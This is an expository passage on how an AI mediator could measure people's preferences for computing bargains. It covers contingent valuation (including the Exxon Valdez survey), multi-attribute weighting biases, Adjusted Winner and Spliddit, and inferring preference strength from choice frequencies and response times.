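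Owning a thing improves a person's disagreement point and also raises the value that the AI records for it. Horowitz and McConnell illustrate the size of this second effect with land conservation. Taking their average ratio of about seven at face value, they suggest that the public would protect about seven times as much land from development if it owned the development rights as it would if it had to buy them from landowners.

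The problem also arises when nobody pays. Suppose a plan for a town would give Ben a playground, for which he would pay $100, and take away his parking space. He would pay $50 to keep the space (his WTP) but would want $130 to give it up (his WTA). If the AI uses WTP for both changes, the plan leaves him $50 better off. If it uses WTA for his loss, the plan leaves him $30 worse off, and the AI has to discard the plan because he would end up below his disagreement point.

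The AI could ask everyone only what they would pay for an outcome (WTP), or only what they would accept to give it up (WTA). If each person's WTA were a fixed multiple of their WTP for every outcome, both sets of answers would lead to the same bargain, even if the multiple differed between people. But the averages in the table suggest that the multiple depends on the good. Suppose Ben would pay $100 to keep a public forest and $100 to keep his bicycle. At the average ratios, he would want about $1,040 to give up the forest and $290 to give up the bicycle. A plan that saves only the bicycle is then half as good as one that saves both on his WTP scale, but 22 percent as good on his WTA scale.

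### The *Exxon Valdez* survey

Ben may value the existence of a forest he never visits. Economists call this *passive-use value*, and no price or behaviour reveals it. *Contingent valuation* tries to measure it by describing a possible programme in a survey and asking people what they would pay for it. The method became bitterly disputed after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989.

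*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes a survey that the state of Alaska commissioned because it wanted to claim damages for an oil spill on behalf of Americans who would never visit the area. The researchers spent 18 months developing the survey, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys covering 720 people. Interviewers then visited a national sample of households. They spent almost half of each 40-minute interview describing the damage and a programme that would prevent another such spill. They then asked whether the respondent would vote for the programme if it cost the household a one-time tax of a certain amount, which varied from person to person.

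The researchers chose a yes-or-no vote because it gives people little reason to lie. If the government can make everyone pay once a programme passes, a person does best to vote yes only if the programme is worth the stated cost to them. Where two designs seemed equally good, the researchers chose the one likely to produce a lower total. For example, they did not show pictures of oiled birds, and they counted "don't know" as a no. They also asked about willingness to pay (WTP), partly because people found those questions more plausible than ones about willingness to accept compensation (WTA).

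The estimate came to about $3 billion, or roughly $30 per American household. A separate estimate put the losses from cancelled recreation at only $4 million. Exxon settled out of court after seeing the survey's results, but it also sponsored a conference whose papers attacked the method.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for future spills, so it asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether the method was reliable. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (1993), Arrow, Solow and colleagues took several of the criticisms seriously. People might state an amount without thinking about what else they would have to give up. They might also be willing to pay $50 to prevent one kind of damage, but not $50 for each of the many kinds a survey could describe.

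The most striking evidence concerned *insensitivity to scope*. In one study, people would pay as much on average to save 2,000 migratory birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. In another, people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region. Defenders replied that the bird survey had described 2,000 birds as much less than 1 percent of the population and 200,000 as about 2 percent, so the programmes may have seemed similar. The panel still found it hard to see how extra birds could be worth nothing when the first 2,000 were worth a good deal.

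This insensitivity would put a person at a large disadvantage in a bargain. Suppose an AI divides a budget between Ana's project and saving birds, which Ben wants, and the whole budget would save 200,000 birds. If both people's utilities are proportional to the money spent, each gets half the budget, and Ben's half saves 100,000 birds. But if Ben's WTP for 2,000 birds is as high as for 200,000, the AI will treat him as fully satisfied with 1 percent of the budget. Both solutions will then give Ana about 99 percent.

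The panel concluded that contingent valuation could provide useful information for assessing damages if a survey followed strict guidelines. Carson and colleagues say that the Alaska survey had already met most of them, including in-person interviews, a yes-or-no vote and checks on whether people understood the programme. The panel also wanted surveys to show that the values people state vary with the scope of what they are valuing.

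In 1994 the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman criticised contingent valuation, concentrating on its insensitivity to scope. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues responded in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?* with a California survey designed to follow the panel's guidelines. Respondents said they would pay more to repair greater environmental damage, which shows that insensitivity isn't inevitable. But a survey can pass this test if people value the larger programme only slightly more, while a bargained outcome depends on how much more they value it.

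Hausman criticised contingent valuation again in 2012, calling it "hopeless". According to the OECD, he listed three persistent problems: hypothetical answers, insensitivity to scope and the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. He thought that respondents invented their answers on the spot and that having no number was better than having a contingent valuation estimate. Carson defended the method in the same journal. If courts had ignored passive use after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, they would have counted only the $4 million for recreation. An AI that ignored passive use would make a similar mistake by treating people as indifferent to everything they don't personally use.

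In 2017, Richard Bishop, Carson and other researchers published a survey about the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Respondents again voted on a programme to prevent a similar spill, at a cost that varied between households. Those told about a shorter list of damage had an average WTP of at least $136 per household. For those told about a longer list, which added harm to dolphins, deep-water corals and other animals, the figure was $153. Multiplied by the number of households, that gives $17.2 billion. Respondents valued preventing the longer list of damage more, as they should, but nobody has an independent way to tell whether 12 percent more is the right difference.

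### Payments that nobody has to make

People also tend to say they would pay more than they actually do, which is called *hypothetical bias*. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003) compared hypothetical with actual payments in 28 studies. The median ratio was 1.35, below the factor of two or three that they note is commonly believed, although a few ratios were very high.

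If Ben overstated every value by 35 percent, the error would cancel in both bargaining solutions, just as Ana's wealth does. The error matters only if he exaggerates some outcomes more than others. In one experiment that Arrow and colleagues discuss, researchers asked people to contribute to keeping water flowing in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn. More people said yes when the contribution was hypothetical than when they had to pay at once, but those who said yes offered similar amounts in both groups. So the bias came mainly from people who said they would contribute but would really have given nothing.

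This kind of error does not cancel out. Suppose Ben would pay $100 for a library and nothing for the rivers, but says he would pay $20 for the rivers. The AI will treat a plan that helps only the rivers as a gain for him, and may count it as part of his share of the bargain. Dividing all his answers by 1.35 would not help, because the AI would still assign the rivers a positive value for him.

Researchers can try to reduce these errors with a carefully designed vote, but a vote reveals little about each person. If Ben votes for a programme that would cost him $60, the AI learns only that the programme is worth at least $60 to him. A survey can combine thousands of such votes into an average for the whole population, which is enough to claim damages for an oil spill. But to compute a bargain, the AI would need Ben's own values for many outcomes. It could ask him a second question with a higher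 or lower cost, as the Alaska survey did, but Carson and colleagues warn that people have less reason to answer the second question honestly. Asking him directly for the most he would pay gives an exact number, but he has no particular reason to make it accurate.

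## Measuring trade-offs among several goals in public decisions

Few people could say what they would pay for a plan that changes a river's fish stocks, its flooding and everyone's taxes at once. Decision analysts list the separate goals, score the plan on each one, and combine the scores. The standard method is *multi-attribute utility theory*, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 book. Agencies have used it to compare airports, water projects and nuclear waste sites, so there is some record of how it works outside the laboratory.

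### A river with three goals

The analyst starts with a *value tree*, which divides a broad aim into goals that can be measured. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) shows one for traffic plans around Helsinki. Its three branches (personal service, the environment and socio-economic effects) divide into ten goals, such as travel time and pollution.

Suppose Ana farms beside a river and Ben fishes in it. They care about what a plan costs the district, how many salmon return each year, and how likely a flood is in any year. The analyst scores each plan from 0 to 1 on each goal, where 0 is the worst level among the plans and 1 is the best. The cost scale runs from $20 million to nothing, the salmon scale from 1,000 to 5,000 fish, and the flood scale from 5 percent to 1 percent. We assume that scores rise in a straight line between these ends, although an analyst would normally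 check this.

The analyst must then find out how much each goal counts. In *swing weighting*, Ana imagines a plan that is worst on every goal. It costs $20 million, leaves 1,000 salmon and has a 5 percent flood risk. She then chooses one goal to move from its worst level to its best. She picks flood risk, so that swing gets 100 points. She gives the cost swing 60 points because she finds it 60 percent as valuable, and the salmon swing 40. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for flood risk, 0.3 for cost and 0.2 for salmon. Ben gives 100 points to salmon, 60 to flood risk and 40 to cost, so his weights are 0.5 for salmon, 0.3 for flood risk and 0.2 for cost.

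A person's utility from a plan is the weighted sum of its scores:

u = w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + w₃·u₃

For example, widening the flood plain scores 0 on cost, 0.75 on salmon and 0.75 on flood risk, so Ana's utility is 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.525.

| Plan | Cost | Salmon | Flood risk | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the river alone | $0 | 2,000 | 5% | 0.35 | 0.325 |
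| Raise the levees | $12 million | 1,000 | 1% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Remove a dam | $8 million | 5,000 | 5% | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Widen the flood plain | $20 million | 4,000 | 2% | 0.525 | 0.60 |

If the river stays as it is when they can't agree, the Nash solution is to widen the flood plain. The two people gain 0.175 and 0.275, and no other plan or lottery gives a higher product of their gains. The KS solution is a lottery with a 74 percent chance of the wider flood plain and a 26 percent chance of the levees, which gives both people 74 percent of their largest possible gain. But swing weights measure strength of preference, so using them for a lottery assumes that neither person minds the risk.

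### When goals don't simply add up

Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, state two independence conditions that the additive formula requires. The first is that preferences over any group of goals do not depend on the fixed levels of the others, so the number of salmon Ana would give up for a lower flood risk must be the same whatever the plan costs. The second is that the size of an improvement on one goal does not depend on the levels of the others.

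If utilities are to represent choices among gambles, adding them across goals requires a stricter condition. Ben must be indifferent between two coin tosses. The first gives him either the best outcome on both goals or the worst on both. The second gives him the best outcome on one goal and the worst on the other, with the coin deciding which goal gets the best. Many people would prefer the second toss because it never leaves them with the worst outcome on both goals.

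Keeney and Raiffa offer a multiplicative formula for some cases where this fails. It requires only that a person's preferences among gambles over any group of goals stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the remaining goals:

1 + K·u = (1 + K·k₁·u₁) × (1 + K·k₂·u₂) × (1 + K·k₃·u₃)

Each k is the utility of a plan that is best on one goal and worst on the others. K is chosen so that a plan that is best on every goal has a utility of 1. If the k's add up to 1, K is zero and the formula reduces to the weighted sum.

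For two goals, the formula becomes

u = k₁·u₁ + k₂·u₂ + K·k₁·k₂·u₁·u₂

Suppose salmon need both clean water and spawning grounds, and Ben rates either one alone at 0.2 on a scale where having both is 1. The last term must then add the remaining 0.6, so K is 15. Equal additive weights would give 0.5 to a plan that only cleans the water, so an AI using them would credit Ben with far more than the 0.2 he gains.

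### Weights that ignore the range

Ana's weight of 0.5 for floods applies only to the change in risk from 5 percent to 1 percent. It doesn't mean that floods matter as much to her as everything else together. If the best available plan lowered the risk only to 3 percent, the change would be half as large and should get 50 points instead of 100.

People rarely make this adjustment. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, showed students three cars that differed in fuel economy and weight. The experimenters said they considered fuel economy twice as important, given the range available. They then doubled every car's mileage, which should have doubled the ratio of the importance weights to four to one. Of 34 students asked simply whether the importance weights should change, 24 said no and only five gave the right answer.

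In an earlier experiment, 20 students rated apartments and sites for gas plants, and then rated them again after the range of one goal had changed. Only one of the 40 new weights was correct, and fewer than half had moved in the right direction. Still, using the students' weights instead of the correct ones changed the best option in only three of the 40 cases. Large errors can leave the top choice unchanged when there are a few distinct options, but every error will change a bargain that divides something finely or uses a lottery.

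In the river example, the error can matter even with four plans. Suppose all the costs double. The scores stay the same because the scale stretches with the costs. If Ana and Ben keep their old weights, the AI therefore still recommends the wider flood plain. But Ana should now give the cost swing 120 points, and Ben should give it 80. With those points, the wider flood plain leaves Ana worse off than no agreement, and no single plan makes both of them better off.

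*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) also found that people adjust their weights too little. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) compares experiments by means of an index that is 1 for a full adjustment and 0 for none. Von Nitzsch and Weber's participants averaged 0.34. In a 1995 experiment by Gregory Fischer, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they traded one goal against another. Asking about specific changes therefore reduces the bias considerably but doesn't remove it.

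Monat illustrates the problem with a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and chooses among cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Stretching this $200 gap over the whole scale makes the cheapest car win, although it is no better than the others on anything else. With the weights Monat calculates for an index of 0.62, the cheapest car still wins, but narrowly.

Monat's remedy is to set the ends of each scale at the best and worst levels the person can imagine or has experienced, and then ask about importance in general. This fits how people seem to think about importance, but it depends on their sense of what is extreme. An AI could use such a scale for the weights and still calculate the ideal point from the options actually available.

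### Splitting goals and changing methods

Weights also depend on how the analyst draws the tree. A goal tends to gain weight when the analyst divides it into more detailed ones, which researchers call the *splitting bias*. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) examined this effect. In an example from Pöyhönen, two broad goals each got about half of the weight on average. When people weighted the goals' parts instead, the four parts of one goal got 64 percent in total and the two parts of the other got 36 percent.

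*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) suggests that people start by giving every item on a list equal weight and then adjust too little. Its model estimates this bias towards equal weights so that an analyst can correct for it. But Pöyhönen warns that averages can mislead. One person included in the averages above gave almost the same weights both times, and for some people splitting a goal lowered its weight.

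Someone who controls the tree could exploit the bias in a bargain. If a fishing club persuaded the planners to list salmon, trout and eels separately, everyone might give more weight to fish without changing their mind about the river.

Different questions about the same tree also produce different weights. In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) had 407 people, mostly students, choose three jobs they might take and two to five goals that mattered to them. Each person then weighted the goals using five methods. All five gave the same best job for 69 percent of participants, and the same ranking of all three jobs for 56 percent.

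The weights themselves differed more. In one method, the analytic hierarchy process, people compare two goals at a time using phrases such as "strongly more important", which stands for a ratio of 5 on the standard scale. In one group that used this scale, the most important goal came out 3.8 times as important as the second, compared with 1.45 times under swing weighting. Some participants used a version in which the phrase stood for a ratio of 2.33, but they chose it almost as often.

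People also favoured round numbers, and in swing weighting 62 percent used only multiples of ten. Someone might give two goals 100 and 80 points, then give a third 50, whatever it is actually worth to them. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suspect that such numbers may only express a ranking. In a later experiment, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen found that answers mainly reflected the order of the goals (*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, 2001). If Ana's 100, 60 and 40 only express a ranking, an AI that computes a bargain from them may be relying on cardinal information she never meant to give.

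The analyst could avoid points by using the *trade-off procedure*, in which people adjust one goal until two imaginary options are equally good. For instance, they might name the flood reduction that would be worth as much as 4,000 more salmon. Sun and colleagues tried this with 336 people choosing an apartment by rent, commute and distance to shops. The goal of middle importance got an average weight of 0.27 when people compared the goals with their most important one, and 0.33 when they compared them with their least important one. For one person, the two weights differed by 0.66.

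The differences may be even larger when one of the methods uses money. Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had 200 people use four methods to weight goals for choosing a nuclear waste site. One method asked them to put a price on each goal. According to Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, the weights from prices did not correlate with those from any other method.

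### Airports, nuclear waste and lakes

Keeney and Raiffa tried their theory on a real decision in 1971, when Mexico's Ministry of Public Works was considering whether to expand Mexico City's airport capacity at the existing airport in Texcoco or at a new site in Zumpango, about 40 kilometres away. They questioned ministry officials about six goals: cost, capacity, travel time to the airport, safety, the number of people displaced, and noise. The six k's added up to 1.89, far more than the 1 that a weighted sum requires, so a weighted sum would have misrepresented their answers. The officials thought that doing well on a few goals would already bring much of the possible benefit.

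The ministry had favoured a quick move to Zumpango, but after the analysis it came to support a gradual approach that left later choices open. The officials thus accepted at least part of the advice. The government kept the main airport where it was, and a second one opened in Zumpango only in 2022.

Lee Merkhofer and Keeney had less success with their analysis of nuclear waste sites. In 1986 the US Department of Energy had to choose three of five possible repository sites for detailed study. Technical experts estimated the effects of each site, and senior managers at the department supplied the value judgments. The analysis ranked Yucca Mountain in Nevada first and Hanford in Washington State last. The department chose Yucca Mountain, Hanford, and a site in Texas that had ranked third. It defended this partly by saying it wanted to study different kinds of rock, since the best three sites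 to study together need not be the three that look best individually. Critics accused it of ignoring its own analysis. In 1987 Congress narrowed the list to Yucca Mountain, and Nevada fought that choice for decades.

Both analyses measured the preferences of officials, so neither was a bargain among the people affected. Finnish researchers have instead interviewed the people who use a lake or river. *Decision analysis interviews in environmental impact assessment* (Marttunen and Hämäläinen, 1995) reports 59 personal interviews about two water projects, in which software built each person's value tree. The researchers wanted to clarify stakeholders' opinions and involve more of them in planning, so they did not compute a settlement for stakeholders to accept or reject.

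Another case is Lake Päijänne, Finland's second largest lake, where regulation began in 1964 to produce more hydropower and reduce flood damage to farms, according to IPBES's *The use of a web-based multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA)*. A project from 1995 to 1999 re-examined the policy because recreation and the environment had become more important to the public. Such work takes a lot of time. Marttunen (2011), in *Lectio praecursoria*, counts more than a hundred meetings and workshops in five projects on Finnish waters.

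### Settlements computed from points

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor went a step further in the 1990s with *Adjusted Winner*, a procedure that calculates a division from the numbers people state. Two people each spread 100 points over the things they are dividing. Suppose Ana and Ben are sharing a cabin, a boat and a van:

| | Ana's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin | 50 | 40 |
| Boat | 20 | 50 |
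| Van | 30 | 10 |

Each thing first goes to whoever gave it more points. Ana gets the cabin and the van, worth 80 points to her, and Ben gets the boat, worth 50 to him. Ana must then give something up until their totals are equal, starting with the thing for which the ratio of her points to Ben's is lowest. That is the cabin, at 1.25, compared with 3 for the van. If she keeps a fraction y of it,

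30 + 50y = 50 + 40(1 − y), so y = 2/3

Each ends up with 63.3 points. They might share the cabin by taking turns, or sell it and split the money.

When the parties get nothing without an agreement, this is the KS solution, because each could get at most 100 points and each receives the same fraction of that. The Nash solution would let Ana keep 82.5 percent of the cabin, which gives her 71.3 points and Ben 57. Both calculations assume that the value of several items together is the sum of their separate values. If the boat is useless to Ben without the cabin's jetty, his points can't reflect that.

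The best-known applications of Adjusted Winner are reconstructions. Brams and Jeffrey Togman applied it to the 1978 Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel and found that the result resembled the actual agreement. But they assigned the points themselves, so the resemblance doesn't show that either government would have accepted a settlement computed from its own answers.

Ordinary people could try something similar on Spliddit, a website that Ariel Procaccia and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University launched in 2014. To divide goods that can't be split, each person distributed 1,000 points among them. When three people valued five goods equally, an early version of the site gave one person three goods and the others one each. A man who was about to divide an inheritance with his brothers wrote in to complain.

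The site later switched to maximising the product of the values people reported. This gives two people two goods each and the third person one, because 400 × 400 × 200 is more than 600 × 200 × 200. In 2016 Procaccia and others proved that the rule always gives an efficient division in which nobody would prefer another person's share once a single well-chosen good is removed from it. If everyone's disagreement value is zero, the rule is the Nash solution restricted to whole goods. Zero may be wrong if a court would otherwise divide a family's estate, because each heir's disagreement point is then what they expect to get in court.

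Tens of thousands of people used Spliddit. But it only recommended divisions, so these numbers don't tell us how often people followed the advice.

Researchers have also computed Nash and KS solutions for water disputes. In 2007 Raquel Salazar and colleagues studied an irrigation district in the Mexican state of Guanajuato, where farmers were overusing and polluting the groundwater. They modeled the farmers and the wider community as two bargainers, one seeking economic benefit and the other less environmental harm. They then compared 12 ways of managing the wells under four bargaining rules, including Nash and KS. This was a research exercise, and neither side had agreed to follow the result. The study used estimates of profits and pollution instead of what farmers or residents said they wanted, which shows how easily such work can leave out measuring people's preferences.

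### Preferences formed in the interview

These biases are errors only if Ana had a definite weight for salmon before anyone asked. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, note that almost all real decisions have no known true weight to compare with the answer. Sun and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often construct their preferences while answering the questions.

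Some decision analysts see this as a reason for long interviews. Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that people valuing nature in a survey seldom have a price in mind already. They wanted researchers to work more like architects helping people build a defensible value than like archaeologists uncovering an existing one, and they recommended multi-attribute methods for this. Ana may never have compared salmon with floods. A good interview lets her learn what each plan would do, notice that two of her answers conflict, and decide which one to keep.

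There is some evidence that this helps. Pöyhönen found that biases from the structure of the tree could shrink when people learned how the method works, although the groups were small and she calls the results preliminary. Marttunen's doctoral work on Finnish waters, *Monitavoitteinen päätösanalyysi vuorovaikutteisen vesistösuunnittelun tukena* (2011), concludes that interactive questioning reduces the risk of biases and mistakes. Sun and colleagues compared the middle goal with both the most and the least important goals, and the combined comparisons gave it a weight of 0.30, between the two earlier figures.

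But an interviewer who helps to build a preference also influences it. If Ana would have settled on 0.27 after one set of questions and 0.33 after another, thinking carefully both times, her share of the bargain depends partly on the interviewer's choice of questions. An AI could at least ask her both sets, show her the difference and let her choose. It would also have to do the same for Ben, because otherwise one of them would enter the bargain with considered weights and the other with round numbers.

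## Inferring strength of preference from choices, response times and reward models

An AI can avoid some of an interviewer's influence by watching what people choose. A single choice shows only which option someone prefers, but people choose more consistently when their preference is stronger. If Ben almost always picks a swimming pool over a car park, but picks a library over the pool only somewhat more than half the time, he probably prefers the pool to the car park more strongly than he prefers the library to the pool.

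The standard way to turn such frequencies into numbers is the *Bradley–Terry rule*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose Ben's utility for each option fluctuates around a fixed value, and he picks whichever option is ahead at that moment. Economists call this a *random utility model*. If the difference between the two fluctuations follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal bell curve, the probability p that Ben picks x over y is

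p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))))

which we can rearrange to

ln(p / (1 − p)) = u(x) − u(y)

The left side is the log-odds of choosing x. If Ben picks x over y 73 percent of the time, x is one unit better for him than y. If he picks x 88 percent of the time, it is two units better, and at 95 percent it is three units better.

An analyst can place Ben's options on a scale without asking him about gambles or money. Suppose he picks the library over the pool 73 percent of the time and the pool over the car park 88 percent of the time. Setting the car park at 0 puts the pool at 2 and the library at 3, so the pool lies two thirds of the way up his scale. The analyst can check this by offering him the library and the car park. He should pick the library 95 percent of the time.

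The rule assumes that the noise has a known shape and is equally large for every question. If Ben is inattentive throughout, all his estimated differences shrink by the same factor, which doesn't affect the bargain. But suppose his noise is twice as large only when he compares the pool with the car park. He then picks the pool 73 percent of the time instead of 88 percent, and the analyst places it halfway up his scale. If Ana ranks the three plans the other way round, with the pool halfway up her scale, and having no agreement is as bad for each of them as their worst plan, the pool should be the Nash solution. The error in Ben's utility makes it look no better than a coin toss between the library and the car park.

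The shape of the noise matters most when choices are nearly unanimous. If people choosing an option 73 percent of the time corresponds to a utility difference of one unit, 99.9 percent corresponds to 6.9 units with logistic noise, but only 5.0 with normal noise.

Without assumptions about the noise in a person's choices, choice frequencies don't even reveal which option has the higher average utility for them. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) gives an example of someone choosing between $1 for certain and a 5 percent chance of $20. Their attitude to risk varies between occasions, and they take the dollar 60 percent of the time. They never favour the dollar by more than 0.83 units of utility, but can favour the lottery by as much as 2.31. The lottery has the higher utility on average, even though they usually turn it down.

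### Typos, medical errors and divided groups

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two improvements to a chatbot's answers. One removes an obvious spelling mistake, and the other removes dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone would pick the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry rule treats the improvements as equally important.

More data would not solve this, because how consistently people choose an option depends on how easily they can tell it is better, as well as on how much better it is. For example, almost anyone offered $10 or $10.01 would take the extra cent every time, because the larger amount is easy to identify.

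Choice frequencies can also mislead when they come from several people. If a group splits 50/50 between two plans, its members may all be indifferent, or half may badly want one plan and half the other. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer plan A by one unit, the other 30 percent prefer plan B by four, and everyone follows the Bradley–Terry rule with the same amount of noise. Together they pick A in 52 percent of comparisons, so an analyst who pools their answers will conclude that A is slightly better, even though the average utility of B is half a unit higher.

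Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, explain that pooling people's answers ranks options by how often they win comparisons (the *Borda rule*), not by their average utility. Collecting more answers doesn't remove the error. Even the correct average wouldn't be enough to compute a bargain. If Ana and Ben want opposite plans equally strongly, their average preference is zero, and an AI given only that average would have no sign that there was anything to bargain over.

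### Adding the time a choice takes

People usually take longer to choose between options they like about equally. Psychologists often explain this with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. If v is the utility difference and b the threshold, the evidence drifts towards the better option at speed v, with random movements on the way. It starts at 0, and the person chooses when it reaches b or −b. The model implies that

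probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

mean time = (b / v) × tanh(bv)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. When v is 0, the mean time is b². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry rule, with 2bv as the difference in utility. The table shows what happens when b is 1.

| Utility difference in Bradley–Terry units | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean time |
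|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| 16 | 99.99999% | 0.13 |

When a preference is weak, changing the utility difference between x and y changes the choice frequencies a lot but the response times very little. Doubling a large difference halves the response time but barely changes the frequencies. If we count each choice of x as 1 and each choice of y as −1, the average choice is tanh(bv). Dividing this by the mean response time gives v/b, which is proportional to the utility difference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) develops a method for training AI that uses this relationship.

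Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer need much weaker assumptions. They don't assume a shape for the noise, only that a choice is faster when the momentary difference in utility is larger. Suppose that, whatever time limit we set, Ben picks the library within the limit at least as often as he picks the pool within it. In symbols,

p × F(t) ≥ (1 − p) × G(t) for every time t

where p is how often he picks the library, F(t) is the share of those choices that take no longer than t, and G(t) is the same share for his choices of the pool. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that the library's average utility must then be at least as high as the pool's.

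The proof uses the fact that choices made within a time limit are those where the momentary difference is above a certain size. The condition therefore means that, for any given size, differences at least that large favour the library at least as often as the pool, so the average difference can't favour the pool. If Ben picks the library in 60 of 100 trials, but takes under a second for 25 of his 40 pool choices and only 10 of his 60 library choices, the condition fails. He may then be like the person who usually takes the dollar.

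A second theorem assumes symmetric noise and compares the sizes of utility differences. Suppose Ben picks the library over the car park in 80 of 100 trials. With symmetric noise, the momentary difference is above its average in half of all trials, and these must be his 50 fastest choices of the library. The response time of the fiftieth fastest therefore corresponds to the average difference. If that time is 1.2 seconds, and the same calculation for the pool and the car park gives 2 seconds, the library is further above the car park than the pool is. We can therefore infer that Ben prefers the library to the pool without asking him to compare them.

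Response times show which differences in utility are larger, but not by how much. A ranking of differences may be enough if there are many options. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that such a ranking identifies a cardinal utility under reasonable assumptions. However, the relation between response time and utility must be the same for every question, and the person has to answer each question many times.

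### Experiments with response times

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, tested how much they could learn about people's preferences from response times. In one experiment, 61 people first had to accept or refuse an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Forty-four refused, and the choice alone could not distinguish between them. But those who took longer to refuse tended to be less averse to losses, as estimated from all 30 of their choices. The rank correlation was 0.43, which is fairly high for a single answer.

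Konovalov and Krajbich also estimated preferences without looking at the choices. They took the slowest tenth of each person's decisions, calculated the preferences that would make the person indifferent in each one, and averaged the results. The correlation with estimates from choices was 0.71 for patience, 0.64 for loss aversion, and 0.44 and 0.56 for two kinds of inequality aversion. In an experiment where people faced the same gambles twice, the choices they later reversed had taken a median of 2.36 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for those they repeated. An AI could use response times to decide which questions to ask again.

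Response times also help to predict new choices. *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times* (Clithero, 2018) found in two experiments that the drift-diffusion model predicted choices better than a logistic model that used choices alone. *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani) applied the theorem about symmetric noise to two sets of choices between gambles. This method correctly predicted 76 and 72 percent of choices between new pairs, compared with 60 and 59 percent for the best standard methods, which assume a particular formula for utility and a particular kind of noise. It was no better than the standard methods at predicting how often people would choose each option, which requires a stronger assumption about noise.

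Predicting which option someone will choose requires only a ranking, so a method that predicts choices well may still not measure the cardinal utilities needed to compute a bargain. There is better evidence that response times improve rankings than that they yield accurate cardinal utilities.

### What else slows people down

A slow answer may come from someone who is almost indifferent, or from someone who is reading carefully. Konovalov and Krajbich list complexity, the size of the stakes and practice among the other influences on response time. Most decisions in their experiments took one to three seconds, and they caution that the results may not extend to slower, more complex decisions. Choosing between plans for a town would be slower and more complex than the choices they tested.

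If Ben is more cautious than Ana, so that his threshold b is higher for every question, all his estimated differences shrink by the same factor and the bargain doesn't change. But if he is more careful when a lot is at stake, his threshold might double for an important question. The estimate v/b would then be half what it should be, and the AI would underestimate the differences that matter most to him.

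Reading time is a problem even if it is the same for every question. If reading adds 0.5 to the mean times for the 2-unit and 8-unit differences in the table, and the analyst doesn't subtract it, the larger difference looks only 2.2 times as large as the smaller one instead of four times. Ben's strong preferences then look weaker relative to his mild ones, which changes the estimated curvature of his utility.

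Response times don't solve the problem of the typo and the medical error either. People can spot a misspelled word at once but may need a minute to work out that a recommended dose is dangerous. An analyst who took faster choices as a sign of stronger preferences would conclude that the typo matters more.

### Response times in preference learning

Developers of language models collect many comparisons, so some researchers have proposed recording how long people take to make each one. For rewards that depend linearly on known features, Sawarni and colleagues proved that the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the strength of people's preferences, while the error of their method, which also uses response times, grows far more slowly. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) similarly found that response times add the most information where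 preferences are strong. But Sawarni and colleagues simulated all the response times in their experiments with the same drift-diffusion model that their method assumes.

Echenique and colleagues use response times to correct for disagreement within a group. They count each choice as 1 or −1 and multiply it by a weight that depends on how long it took. They set the weights so that the average of the weighted choices equals the group's average utility difference, even if each person answers only once and anonymously. They tested the method on 98 people who had chosen between smaller amounts of money now and $10 later. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match with the group's average preferences, it scored about 0.998, compared with 0.993 or 0.994 for the Bradley–Terry rule. The Bradley–Terry rule was already so accurate for this group that the correction made little difference. The method assumes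 that everyone has the same threshold, and it recovers only the group's average.

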